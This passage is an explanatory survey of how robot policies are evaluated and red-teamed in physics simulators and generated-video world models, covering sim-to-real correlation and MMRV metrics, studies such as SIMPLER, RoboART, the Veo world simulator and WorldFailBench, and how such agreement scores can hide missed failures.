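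$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-\bar{R})(S_i-\bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-\bar{R})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-\bar{S})^2}}.$$

The numerator is large when the policies that score above average in reality also score above average in simulation. The denominator keeps the result between -1 and 1. Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, adding ten points to every simulated score, or halving them all, leaves r unchanged.

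Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of this measure. It drops when a simulator gets the order right but the points lie on a curve. And if the policies are about equally good, chance differences between a few real trials can change it drastically. They therefore proposed a second measure, mean maximum rank violation:

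$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le N}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if simulation and reality disagree about which of two policies is better, and 0 if they agree. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator misranks relative to it. MMRV is the average of these gaps. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 78% and 30% of the time. If the simulator swaps the first two, the gaps are 2, 2 and 0 points, and MMRV is about 0.013. If it reverses the whole order, the gaps are 50, 48 and 50 points, and MMRV is about 0.49. Researchers use the same two measures for world models.

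### What it took to reach agreement

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, which simulates two common robot set-ups, and ran more than 1,500 paired trials of policies trained on recordings of real robots. For one of the robots, they compared six policies on three kinds of task: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.924 and was lowest, at 0.855, for moving objects. MMRV averaged 0.056 and was 0.111 at worst.

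To get this result, they had to correct both the simulated arm's motion and its camera images. They replayed recorded commands in simulation and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated hand followed the real hand's path. With the real controller's settings, the simulated gripper had missed the can. They also pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, copied real textures onto those objects and recoloured the arm. Correcting only some of the visual differences could make the simulation less accurate at ranking policies. In a test with three policies on the drawer tasks, MMRV was 0.142 when they corrected the background and the drawer but not the arm, compared with 0.087 with no visual corrections and 0.050 when they corrected everything.

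SIMPLER also predicted how policies respond to visual changes. Unfamiliar patterned table tops lowered two policies' real success by 25% on average, and plain ones by 4%. In simulation, the drops were 24% and 2%. A policy called Octo-Base appeared unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm in simulation, so Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's performance did drop more than a rival policy's. This result is better evidence for the simulator than a high correlation, because the prediction came before the real trial.

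Soft objects take more work to simulate. Zhang and colleagues tested four policy designs, each at several stages of training, on three tasks. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.944 for packing the toy into a box, 0.915 for pushing a T-shaped block and 0.901 for threading the rope through a clip. The correlation for the block fell to 0.529 when they didn't match the simulated colours to the robot's cameras, and the correlation for the toy fell to 0.694 when they didn't fit the stiffness of each simulated spring.

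In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues changed the policies as well as the simulator. Their system turns a two-to-five-minute video into a simulated scene with less than 20 minutes of human work. They compared five policies in six scenes, using 600 real rollouts and over 93,000 simulated ones, and gave partial credit for reaching or lifting an object. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.83. The lowest for any scene was 0.81, although, unlike the average, they calculated that figure without resampling the runs.

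The original policies' simulated and real success rates didn't agree well enough to rank the policies accurately. Jain and colleagues suspected that small visual flaws in the simulator, such as missing shadows between objects, were the cause. They gave each policy extra training, called co-training, on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. This took less than 25 minutes, and training for too long made the agreement worse. They then ran the co-trained copy in the simulator and the original on the real robot.

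These trials are not strictly paired, because the two robots run different policies. Using different policies seems reasonable for ranking, since the original would never encounter the simulator's missing shadows in a real kitchen. But it makes an individual pass in simulation harder to interpret. If co-training made the copy grip more carefully, it could succeed where the original fails, even in a perfect simulator.

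*SimFoundry* made the simulated joints follow commands more closely and did not change its policies. It tested five policies on four fairly easy tasks and three policies on three harder ones. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.911 and was lowest, at 0.810, for clearing a table. MMRV averaged 0.018. *SimFoundry* also ran its policies in POLARIS without co-training. There the correlation averaged only about 0.31 over the six tasks for which it could be calculated, and it was -0.396 for putting a cup in a bowl. This comparison comes from the makers of a competing system, but it suggests that POLARIS depends heavily on co-training.

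### Does the agreement carry over?

A simulator may agree with reality for one group of policies but not for another. *AutoEval* (2025), which automates tests on real robots, used one of SIMPLER's scenes and built another with the same method. The simulated scores tracked human-run real tests less well than AutoEval's automated real tests did. *AutoEval* left out a third scene, which contained a cloth, because the simulator couldn't model cloth.

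*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using the same five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn images and instructions into movements. The comparison covered nine tabletop tasks and four kinds of change: to the image, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the object. The researchers ran 20 simulated rollouts and 5 real ones for each combination.

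| Simulator | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.672 (image) |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.241 (image) |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.086 (wording) |

SIMPLER's average was less than half the figure Li and colleagues reported, probably in part because the policies and tasks were different. VLA-Arena did badly with changed images but scored 0.987 with changed wording. A correlation is therefore specific to the simulator, policies, tasks and changes tested, and developers who alter any of these should measure it again. The figures are also imprecise. With five runs on each of nine tasks, the measured success rates of two policies that both succeed 60% of the time would differ by ten points or more about a third of the time.

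The study also compared which kinds of change hurt performance most, which is closer to what a red team wants to know. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new layouts. REALM produced the same top two in the same order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance most, so a red team that relied on it might have worked on the wrong weakness. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects.

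Training the policies on ten simulated demonstrations per task raised REALM's average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878. With 20 demonstrations, the ranking was still reasonable, but REALM showed less accurately how much each change hurt performance than it had with no extra training. The researchers think the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as new wording. Extra training meant to improve the ranking can apparently hide the weaknesses a red team is looking for.

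### How agreement can look better than it is

Small numbers of policies can produce high correlations by luck. If simulated scores had nothing to do with real ones, and both followed a bell curve, the correlation would still exceed 0.9 about one time in seven with three policies, and about one time in fifty with five. All seven of *SimFoundry*'s correlations are above 0.8, which is very unlikely to be luck. But its result for one of the three-policy tasks, throwing away a cup in a bin with a lid, is much weaker than it looks:

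| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 20% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 48% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0% | 0% |

The correlation is 0.910. Each rate comes from 25 runs, so the 4% rate reflects one success, the only one in 75 simulated runs. If that run had also failed, all three simulated rates would have been zero and the correlation would have been undefined.

Large differences in quality between the policies also raise the correlation. Suppose three good policies succeed 70%, 75% and 80% of the time in reality, and 80%, 75% and 70% in simulation. The simulator ranks them in reverse, so the correlation is -1. If the developers add an untrained policy that always fails in both settings, the correlation rises to 0.98. MMRV is then about 0.06, close to the average that Li and colleagues report. Their six policies included one from the beginning of its training and another from 15%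 of the way through, and Jain and colleagues' five included an early version of π0. Including such policies is fair if developers want to follow a policy's progress during training, but the resulting scores are weak evidence of whether the simulator can separate two finished policies.

Combining tasks can have a similar effect. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, calculates one correlation over 16 pairs of method and task. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task and 20% and 10% on a hard one, and the simulator swaps the two scores within each task. The combined correlation is 0.96 because the simulator reproduces the large difference in difficulty between the tasks, even though it ranks the policies incorrectly on both. *H2RBench* also calculates MMRV within each task, which would reveal the incorrect rankings.

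MMRV can also be low when a simulator can't distinguish between policies. If every policy always fails in simulation, MMRV equals the best real success rate minus the average one. For policies that really succeed 70%, 72%, 74% and 76% of the time, that is only 0.03. Zhang and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem in IsaacLab, the standard simulator they used for comparison. Its MMRV on the rope task was fairly low because nearly all its success rates were low, which left fewer chances to rank policies wrongly.

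Developers can also tune a simulator to the policies it will be used to evaluate, as Kadian and colleagues did when they turned off wall-sliding in Habitat. Jain and colleagues tried several amounts of extra training, as did the 2026 comparison of three simulators, and both measured the effect using the same policies for which they report agreement. Their agreement figures may therefore be somewhat too high for a new policy. To check, developers could tune the simulator using half of their policies and measure agreement on the other half.

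### Perfect agreement with half the failures missing

Suppose developers avoid all of these problems and get the following results for four versions of the dish robot's policy:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real failures | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| D | 80% | 90% | 20% | 10% |

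Each simulated success rate is 50 percentage points plus half the real rate, so the plotted rates lie on a straight line and the correlation is exactly 1. The simulator also ranks the policies correctly, so MMRV is 0. But every policy, including D, the best one, fails half as often in simulation as in reality. If D stacks 30 loads of dishes a day, the developers would expect three failures, but the family would see six.

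In 100 matched runs, D would fail 20 times in reality and 10 times in simulation, so the simulator must miss at least 10 real failures. It could miss all 20 if the 10 simulated failures happened in other runs. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and precision anywhere from 0% to 100%, without changing the perfect agreement scores.

Simulated and real success rates can correlate even when the simulated and real robots do different tasks. *SimFoundry* tested policies on putting a marker in a drawer and closing it, and found a correlation of 0.915. It then started the simulated robot with the drawer already open, while the real robot still had to open it, and the correlation rose to 0.981. There was a good reason for the change, which was to find out which stage of the task causes trouble, but the easier start probably also made up for a simulator that was too hard.

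Zhang and colleagues' data show how matching averages can hide individual errors. They replayed the commands from 897 real runs in their simulator, which removed any effect of the camera images. The real and simulated robots each succeeded in 511 runs, but the simulator turned 66 real failures into successes and 66 real successes into failures.

| Task | Real failures | Missed failures | Miss rate | Spurious failures |
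|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing the toy | 169 | 37 | 22% | 25 |
| Threading the rope | 105 | 28 | 27% | 24 |
| Pushing the block | 112 | 1 | 1% | 17 |
| All three | 386 | 66 | 17% | 66 |

The simulator still got 85% of the runs right, which is good for soft objects. The test was open-loop, meaning it replayed recorded commands, so the policies couldn't correct small errors or make them worse. The simulator's miss rate could be higher or lower when the policies can react.

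### When a ranking is enough

Many developers would reply that they only want to know which policy is better. Li and colleagues say they aim to get relative performance right, not to copy reality exactly, and don't intend to replace real tests. This is a good reply for everyday development. Someone with ten versions of a policy and time to test two on a real robot needs a simulator to help pick the right two. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which developers could have used the simulator to choose which version to keep. One policy became better at packing the toy until its 5,000th training step, then much worse by its 7,000th, both in simulation and in reality.

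A ranking is not enough for deciding whether to put a robot in someone's home, because even the top-ranked robot may drop knives. Jain and colleagues say that simulated success rates could still match real ones much more closely. Developers can correct a simulated rate with a small number of real trials, but even a correct rate counts a dropped spoon and a dropped knife as one failure each. Before release, developers also need to know which failures could hurt someone and how often the real robot would have them.

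## How are robots red-teamed in generated video, and what has it found?

To test whether the dish robot might hurt someone, developers need scenes with knives, hot pans and children's hands. For a physics simulator, they have to find or build a 3D model of each one. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a report from Google DeepMind, adds that soft objects and people are hard to simulate accurately, and that making simulated images look real can take months of expert work. With a generative image editor, developers can instead take a picture from the robot's camera and type "add a kitchen knife among the plates". They can then use the edited picture alone to estimate how well the policy would do, or have a world model generate a video of the policy acting in that scene.

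### Predicting failure from one edited image

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a system that works only from pictures and never runs the policy in the changed scene. It starts with pictures the robot's cameras took at the beginning of ordinary runs. An image editor, Imagen 3, makes four edited versions of each picture, following an instruction such as adding a black bin at the edge of the table. An AI model that reads both images and text then picks the version that best fits the instruction. If none fits, RoboART drops the picture.

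The next step measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. Before a policy chooses an action, its neural network turns the camera image into a long list of numbers. Let φ(o) be the list for an edited image o, and let oᵢ be the ordinary images from training. The simplest version of the score is

$$s(o) = \min_i \left(1 - \frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}\right).$$

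The fraction is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so an image that the network treats just like a training image scores 0. In the experiments, the researchers averaged the distances to the 5 or 10 closest training images.

RoboART then uses ordinary images to set a threshold above which an image is flagged. If the dish robot normally succeeds 80% of the time, the threshold is the score that 20 out of 100 ordinary images exceed. If 100 images are then edited to dim the kitchen light and 70 of them exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate in dim light is 30%. This matches the number of flagged images to the number of failures in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't check that the flagged images come from the runs that failed. RoboART can therefore estimate a failure rate without being able to tell which runs will fail.

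Majumdar and colleagues tested the predictions on a real robot arm that grasps blocks, soft toys and small cans. They trained two policies on more than 3,000 demonstrations, and both succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. They predicted how well each policy would do in twelve changed conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table surface, four added objects, a person near the table and a different table height. They then set up each condition for real and ran each policy in it at least 20 times, for more than 500 trials in total.

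Predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the conditions, was 0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height by a few centimetres would matter much more than a person standing nearby. On the real robot, the height change cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference. A developer might have expected the height to matter little, because the training data included objects all over the table.

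The researchers describe the average errors as roughly what chance would produce with 20 trials per condition, which seems right for the first policy. If the true success rate were 50%, even a perfect prediction would differ from the result of 20 trials by about 9 points on average, and by less if the true rate were higher or lower. But the second policy's average error of 19 points is about twice that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

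The predictions also helped the researchers decide where to collect more training data. They recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst, which were blue light, a blue table and the changed height. Retraining on these demonstrations made the policy two to seven times as successful in those conditions, and two to five times as successful under the other colours of light and table. However, the researchers compared the retrained policy with the original, so the results don't show whether the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions would have helped as much.

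RoboART's edited images also contain errors. When the editor changes the colour of the light, it leaves the shadows unchanged. It edits the overhead and wrist camera images separately, so an added bin can have a different shape in each. More fundamentally, RoboART can only respond to changes that are visible on camera. If somebody replaces a mug with a heavier one that looks the same, the score doesn't change, so RoboART would miss any failure that the extra weight caused.

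### Running the policy in a generated video

In the Veo study, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025, the researchers also begin by editing an image, but they then let the policy act. They edit a picture from the robot's overhead camera and change the instruction to match. A version of the video generator Veo 2 generates the matching views from the robot's other three cameras, one at the side and one on each wrist. The policy receives all four images and plans one second of movement. A second version, which the researchers trained further on recordings of robots, generates the video that the four cameras would record during that movement. The policy then plans its next movement from the new images. The run ends after 8 seconds, and a person watches the video and marks it a success or failure.

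The researchers first checked the method on ordinary scenes. They compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with typos or in other languages. Each generated run started from the first camera images of a matching real scene. The study used more than 1,600 real trials in total, including those on edited scenes. The researchers could accurately rank the eight versions from the generated videos, and predicted success rates correlated with real ones.

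The researchers tested five of the eight versions in edited scenes with four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an instruction to handle an object missing from the robot's training data. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the correlation between predicted and real success across the four kinds of change was 0.86, and MMRV, averaged over kinds of change instead of policies, was 0.06. In both the videos and the real tests, the toys reduced success the least, the cloth reduced it more, and the unfamiliar objects reduced it the most.

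This is good evidence that generated video can show which changes a policy handles worst, although the 0.86 correlation comes from only four points, and luck alone would produce one that high about one time in 14. Luck is a less likely explanation because the researchers also found strong correlations when they compared the five versions of the policy within each kind of change, especially for the cloth and the toys. Every version did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

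The videos can also show why a policy fails. In one edited scene, the researchers told the robot to put a pink brush in a bowl, and it went for a banana instead. In a large share of the best policy's failures with unfamiliar objects, the robot likewise reached for something more familiar. Developers who saw this would know to work on how the policy follows instructions rather than on its grip. RoboART can't show why a policy fails, because it never generates movement.

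### Predicted success was too low

Predicted success rates were lower than real ones in both ordinary and edited scenes, so in matched runs, spurious failures outnumbered missed ones. The researchers could have used these runs to count how many real failures the videos missed, but they report overall success rates instead, which don't give that number.

The low predictions probably come partly from the video model's trouble simulating contact, which the researchers list among its limits. Other world models have the opposite problem, an optimism bias, and generate videos of success after actions that should lead to failure.

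### A hand and a pair of scissors

The researchers also searched for unsafe behaviour, using scenes in which the danger depends on how the robot carries out the request. An instruction to pour bleach onto an electronic device would not qualify, because it is dangerous however the robot carries it out, and a filter could reject it before the robot moves. The researchers used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each proposed scene. They kept it only if it contained a hazard, the danger was clear only from the image and the request together, and the robot could make a mistake. For example, the request might be "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe, or a person might be within the robot's reach.

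In one generated video, a robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and its gripper touched the hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot was told to close a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it. It closed the laptop without moving the scissors, which could break the screen. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

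A success rate would hide hazards like these. A robot that closes a laptop on a pair of scissors has done what it was told, so a test that only checks whether the laptop is closed would count the run as a success. The two cases are also fairly strong evidence that the method can find real hazards, because the researchers predicted the behaviour before they saw it on hardware.

The real trials are much weaker evidence that the method finds most hazards. The researchers describe trials of scenes in which the video had shown unsafe behaviour. They don't report how often the generated robot avoids the hand but the real one touches it, or what share of all the predicted unsafe behaviours recurred in reality. Google DeepMind made the policies, the video generator and the image editor, so it would be useful for an outside group to measure both rates.

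Props would make that check practical. Developers could randomly choose 60 scenes in which the generated dish robot behaved safely, and stage them with a rubber hand and a blunt knife. If the real robot behaved safely in all 60, they could be 95% confident that it would behave unsafely in fewer than about 5% of such scenes. That rate would still be far too high for a robot that works around children, so they would need many more trials to rule out a serious risk. The trials also wouldn't test how the robot responds when a child pulls away or reaches for the same mug, because a rubber hand stays still.

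### Objects that appear from nowhere

The Veo researchers say that their model still simulates contact poorly, particularly with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. An error like this could easily make a safety test misleading. If a second knife appeared in the gripper's path, the video might show a dangerous collision that could not happen in the real kitchen.

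The 8-second limit also excludes hazards that take longer to develop. The dish robot might leave a mug on the edge of the rack, then knock it off with a plate 20 seconds later. An 8-second video would end with the mug still in place, and the person scoring it would probably mark a success. The researchers want to generate consistent video from all four cameras for a minute or more, but say they have not yet done so. They also want to generate video faster and have an AI model score it, since a person had to score every generated run in the study.

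Some of the physical causes of failure from earlier sections are hard to test in generated video. The video model receives camera images and the positions that the robot's arms should move to. It has no setting for the weight of a mug, the friction of a worn fingertip or an encoder that has drifted by 0.3 degrees. It generates the mug's motion from the mug's appearance, based on its training. A red team can add a knife or a hand to the scene, but it can't make a dry-looking handle slippery. Majumdar and colleagues suggest using a physics simulator for hidden properties such as mass, though they warn that its camera images may be unrealistic. Developers could use generated video for hazards that depend on what is in the scene and a physics simulator for changes in weight and friction.

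### Generated roads

Companies that make self-driving cars also use generated video, because dangerous situations on the road are rare and unsafe to stage. The British company Wayve developed a series of driving world models called GAIA. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates matching video for several car cameras at once, in British, American and German surroundings. Developers can control features such as the car's movement, the positions of other road users and the weather.

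Wayve launched GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, in December 2025 and intends it mainly for testing. According to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025), it has 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), twice as many as GAIA-2. Wayve trained it on ten times as much data. Developers can use it to create dangerous "what if" versions of a situation, to test a driving system on vehicles with different camera arrangements, and to change how a scene looks while checking that the car still drives well. The last use is similar to what the Veo researchers did when they put a coloured cloth under the robot's objects.

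There is much less public evidence for GAIA-3 than for the Veo study. Wayve says that simulated results closely matched real driving in early studies, but James gives no correlation, error rate or number of real drives. EVMagz, a trade publication, describes the studies as internal tests. Wayve also says that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests to a fifth of what it was. Presumably Wayve now discards fewer generated scenes as unusable, which would save time. But a scene can be realistic enough to keep and still show the car braking safely when the real car would hit someone.

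Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government to check whether models such as GAIA-3 are suitable for formal safety evaluation. NVIDIA has a system similar to GAIA-3 called OmniDreams, in which the driving policy reacts to the generated video, and Waymo (2026) has announced a world model for simulating rare and complex situations.

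## Do generated worlds reproduce the way robots fail?

A world model can reveal a robot's failures only if the videos it generates show them. Suppose the dish robot closes its gripper too loosely and the real mug falls. If the generated mug stays in the gripper and ends up on the rack, the developers will record a pass. A world model can also show failures that wouldn't happen in the real world, or show a real failure with the wrong cause.

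### Why a bad action can end well on video

World models for robots learn mostly from recordings of tasks that went well, because people usually record demonstrations for a robot to imitate and discard the failed attempts. A model that has seen thousands of mugs reach the rack may put the next mug there too, whatever the gripper does. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, call this optimism bias. They suggest that two influences shape each generated video:

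$$p(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}) \times p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action}).$$

The first factor depends only on the opening image, and the second adjusts for the commanded action. Suppose the opening image shows a gripper beside a mug, and the model's odds of success from that image alone are 99 to 1. A command to grip loosely then divides those odds by 20. The combined odds are 99 to 20, so the mug reaches the rack in about 83% of the generated videos, down from 99% without the adjustment, even if the real mug would fall every time.

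To measure the bias, Yang and colleagues define

$$\text{OB} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\hat{v}^{-})\,\right],$$

where v̂⁻ is a video generated from an action that would fail in reality. Y is 1 if the video shows the task completed and 0 if it doesn't, and the average covers different scenes, tasks and faults. Optimism bias is therefore a miss rate, measured only on actions that somebody has deliberately spoiled. The researchers report its opposite, failure preservation, which is 100% minus the bias.

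### Replaying actions with a fault added

Yang and colleagues took recordings of tasks such as picking up fruit, pouring and folding, and altered the motor commands in six ways. They halved the commands to the fingers, opened the hand while it was carrying the object, made it let go early, shook the arms, tilted the wrists by about 46 degrees, or made the arm overshoot. Some of the 12 world-model set-ups take text instead of motor commands, so the researchers described the same faults to them in words. An AI model then compared the last part of each video generated with a fault with the video generated from the original commands. If the object was in much the same place or state in both, the researchers counted the case as optimism bias.

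| World model | Input | Tasks completed with original actions | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | Motor commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same, after training on one robot | Motor commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | Motor commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same, after training on one robot | Motor commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
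| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

Extra training on recordings of one humanoid robot, the GR-1, made the smaller DreamDojo much better at showing successful tasks but apparently worse at showing failed ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on successes improves normal performance but does not teach a model what failure looks like.

The evidence is weaker than the precise scores suggest. All but one of the failure-preservation scores for the 12 set-ups match fractions of 39, so the drop was probably from 19 cases to 9. A drop that large would rarely happen by chance if the cases were independent, but several of them share a starting scene. The larger DreamDojo preserved failure in about 5 of 39 cases both before and after the training, so it didn't show the same drop.

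The comparison also does not quite match the definition, because the AI judge checks whether the ending changed, not whether the task succeeded. Before the extra training, the smaller DreamDojo rarely completed a task even with good commands. If its videos were unstable, two of them could end differently by chance, and the judge would count that as a preserved failure. Part of the drop from 48.7% to 23.1% may therefore have come from the videos becoming steadier.

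The researchers also did not run the altered commands on a robot. They assume that every alteration causes a failure, but a hand given half its usual command might still hold a light apple. Four of the six alterations affect only the left arm or hand, so they would not cause a failure in a task that the robot performs with its right.

A generated video can look convincing and still leave out a failure. When an instruction described a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, a text-driven model, Wan 2.2, generated a clean, realistic lift instead, and all 16 frames passed a check for distorted or missing objects. Kling 3.0 Omni completed every task with the original instructions and kept objects consistent when something hid them from view, but it preserved only about a third of the failures.

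### The right outcome for the wrong reason

Yang and colleagues' test is open-loop, so no policy reacts to the video. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead ran closed-loop tests, in which a policy chose each movement from the images a world model had just generated. They tested seven world models with five policies on 20 tasks from RoboTwin, the simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. For each policy and task, they compared 50 runs in RoboTwin with 50 generated runs that started from the same images.

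Annotators sorted the failures into two types. In a planning failure, the robot chooses the wrong object or does things in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it tries to do the right thing but misses the object, drops it or puts it down badly. If f is the share of all runs that end in a given type of failure, the error for one policy on one task is

$$\text{TFE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left|f^{\,\text{ref}}_{\text{plan}} - f^{\,\text{gen}}_{\text{plan}}\right| + \left|f^{\,\text{ref}}_{\text{exec}} - f^{\,\text{gen}}_{\text{exec}}\right|\right),$$

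where "ref" stands for the reference runs and "gen" for the generated ones. Suppose the dish robot drops a mug in 30% of reference runs and picks up the wrong dish in 10%, while the generated robot does the reverse. The success rate is 60% in both, but the error is 20 percentage points, and developers who trusted the videos would work on the robot's understanding of instructions instead of its grip.

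The world models' average error on RoboTwin ranged from 15.9 points for DW05 to 33.5 for Cosmos-Predict-2.5. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same policies in RoboTwin twice, the results differed by only 6.1 points, so chance explains a fairly small part of the world models' errors.

The researchers also recorded the stage at which each run failed. In one task, the robot must arrange three blocks by size. A policy called FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66% of RoboTwin runs and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos, it failed at grasping the small block in 6% of runs and at placing a block in 46%. Overall failure rates were much closer, at 88% or more in RoboTwin and 76% or more in the videos, so comparing only success rates would have hidden most of DreamDojo's error. Another world model, BWM, matched RoboTwin's 66% grasping failure rate exactly on this task.

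DW05 was also the best at comparing policies by success rate, with an average correlation of 0.597 between generated and reference results. But its correlation for the stage of failure was 0.052, and no model exceeded 0.095. Two sets of RoboTwin runs correlated with each other at 0.942 for success and 0.903 for stage of failure. The researchers calculated these correlations within each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks didn't inflate them.

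### When a small change makes a robot fail

A red team often wants to know how far it can change a scene before the robot starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps in RoboTwin and ran a policy ten times at each step. They chose 60 pairs of neighbouring steps between which the success rate changed by at least 30 points. They then reran the policy at both steps of each pair with new random seeds and compared the change in success rate with the change each world model predicted.

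Seven world models, each tested on 60 pairs, understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success in RoboTwin from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted that success would rise, and one predicted no change. The other two, A2World and GE-Sim 2.0, predicted a drop of 20 points. With ten runs at each angle, a 20-point drop is a difference of two runs, which chance could easily produce.

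This test compares the world models with RoboTwin, which is itself a physics simulator, and not with a real robot turning a bottle. The researchers had trained each model further on RoboTwin data, so it is fair to test whether the models reproduce RoboTwin, but the results don't show how well they would predict a real robot's limits. RoboTwin also has faults, including the one that threw a can out of its basket, so a world model that disagrees with it could occasionally be closer to reality.

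The way the researchers chose the pairs also makes understatement likely, because they tested the world models only where RoboTwin showed a large change. If a world model made the bottle task fail 20 degrees later than RoboTwin did, it would show no change between the two tested angles, just like a model in which the angle had no effect. The first model would be more useful to a developer, though, because it would still give a rough warning. The test also can't show how often world models produce sudden failures where RoboTwin has none.

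### Results from a real humanoid

WorldFailBench includes 400 runs in which a real G1 humanoid robot swept rubbish into a dustpan or put clothes in a basket. Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of a policy on each task and compared the real runs with videos from six world models. Depending on the version, the robot succeeded in 28% to 65% of the real sweeping runs and 28% to 78% of the real clothes runs.

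The average error in the frequency of planning and execution failures was about 9 percentage points for the two best world models, GE-Sim 2.0 and A2World, and 24 for the worst, Cosmos-Predict-2.5. These errors were smaller than on RoboTwin. The researchers didn't repeat the real runs to see how much they vary. As a rough estimate, if a policy fails in execution 40% of the time and in planning 10% of the time, two batches of 50 real runs would differ by about 6 points on this measure by chance alone. The two best models therefore came fairly close to the accuracy of a second batch of real runs.

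But it would be hard to know in advance which world model to trust. The researchers calculated how well each model reproduced the differences between the four versions of the policy. For sweeping, A2World was the best of the six, with correlations of 0.51 for the type of failure and 0.47 for the stage, but for clothes its correlations were -0.21 and 0.05. With only four versions per task, much of this variation could be due to chance. The researchers did not test how small changes to the scene affected the real humanoid, so the finding that world models understate the effects of such changes comes entirely from simulation.

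### Too much success or too much failure

Several studies have found that generated robots can fail too often, the opposite of what optimism bias would suggest. In the Veo study, predicted success rates were lower than real ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested six world models against LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, and some of them predicted far too many failures. In a task where the robot puts a soup tin and a jar of sauce in a basket, three policies failed to grasp the soup in 18%, 36% and 26% of LIBERO runs. In DreamDojo's videos, the same policies failed to grasp it in 100%, 100% and 98% of runs.

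Both errors can occur in the same world model. Let s be the real success rate, m the share of real failures that a world model turns into successes, and u the share of real successes that it turns into failures. The predicted success rate is then

$$\hat{s} = (1-u)\,s + m\,(1-s).$$

If m is 50% and u is 30%, a policy that really succeeds 20% of the time would appear to succeed 54% of the time, while one that really succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 68% of the time. The world model would overestimate the weak policy's success rate and underestimate the strong one's, but it would still rank them correctly.

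The same formula shows why world models understate the effect of a change in the scene. If m and u stay the same, the predicted change is

$$\Delta\hat{s} = (1-u-m)\,\Delta s,$$

so both errors shrink it. With the values above, a real drop from 100% to 0% would appear as a drop from 70% to 50%. A far more pessimistic model, with m at 10% and u at 70%, would show a drop from 30% to 10%, which is also 20 points. The 95.2% figure therefore can't show whether world models are too optimistic. On LIBERO, turning a book by a further 10 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 70%, and three world models predicted no change because they showed the policy failing every time at both angles.

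Training seems to strongly influence whether a world model shows too many successes or too many failures. Before DreamDojo's extra training on the GR-1, its videos showed only 14% of tasks succeeding, even though the commands should mostly have worked. Afterwards, the figure was 92% on recordings similar to its training data but roughly 7% on unfamiliar ones. The trained model therefore overestimated success in familiar scenes and underestimated it in unfamiliar ones. Because a red team creates unfamiliar scenes, it may see more spurious failures than a developer who tests the same policy in ordinary ones.

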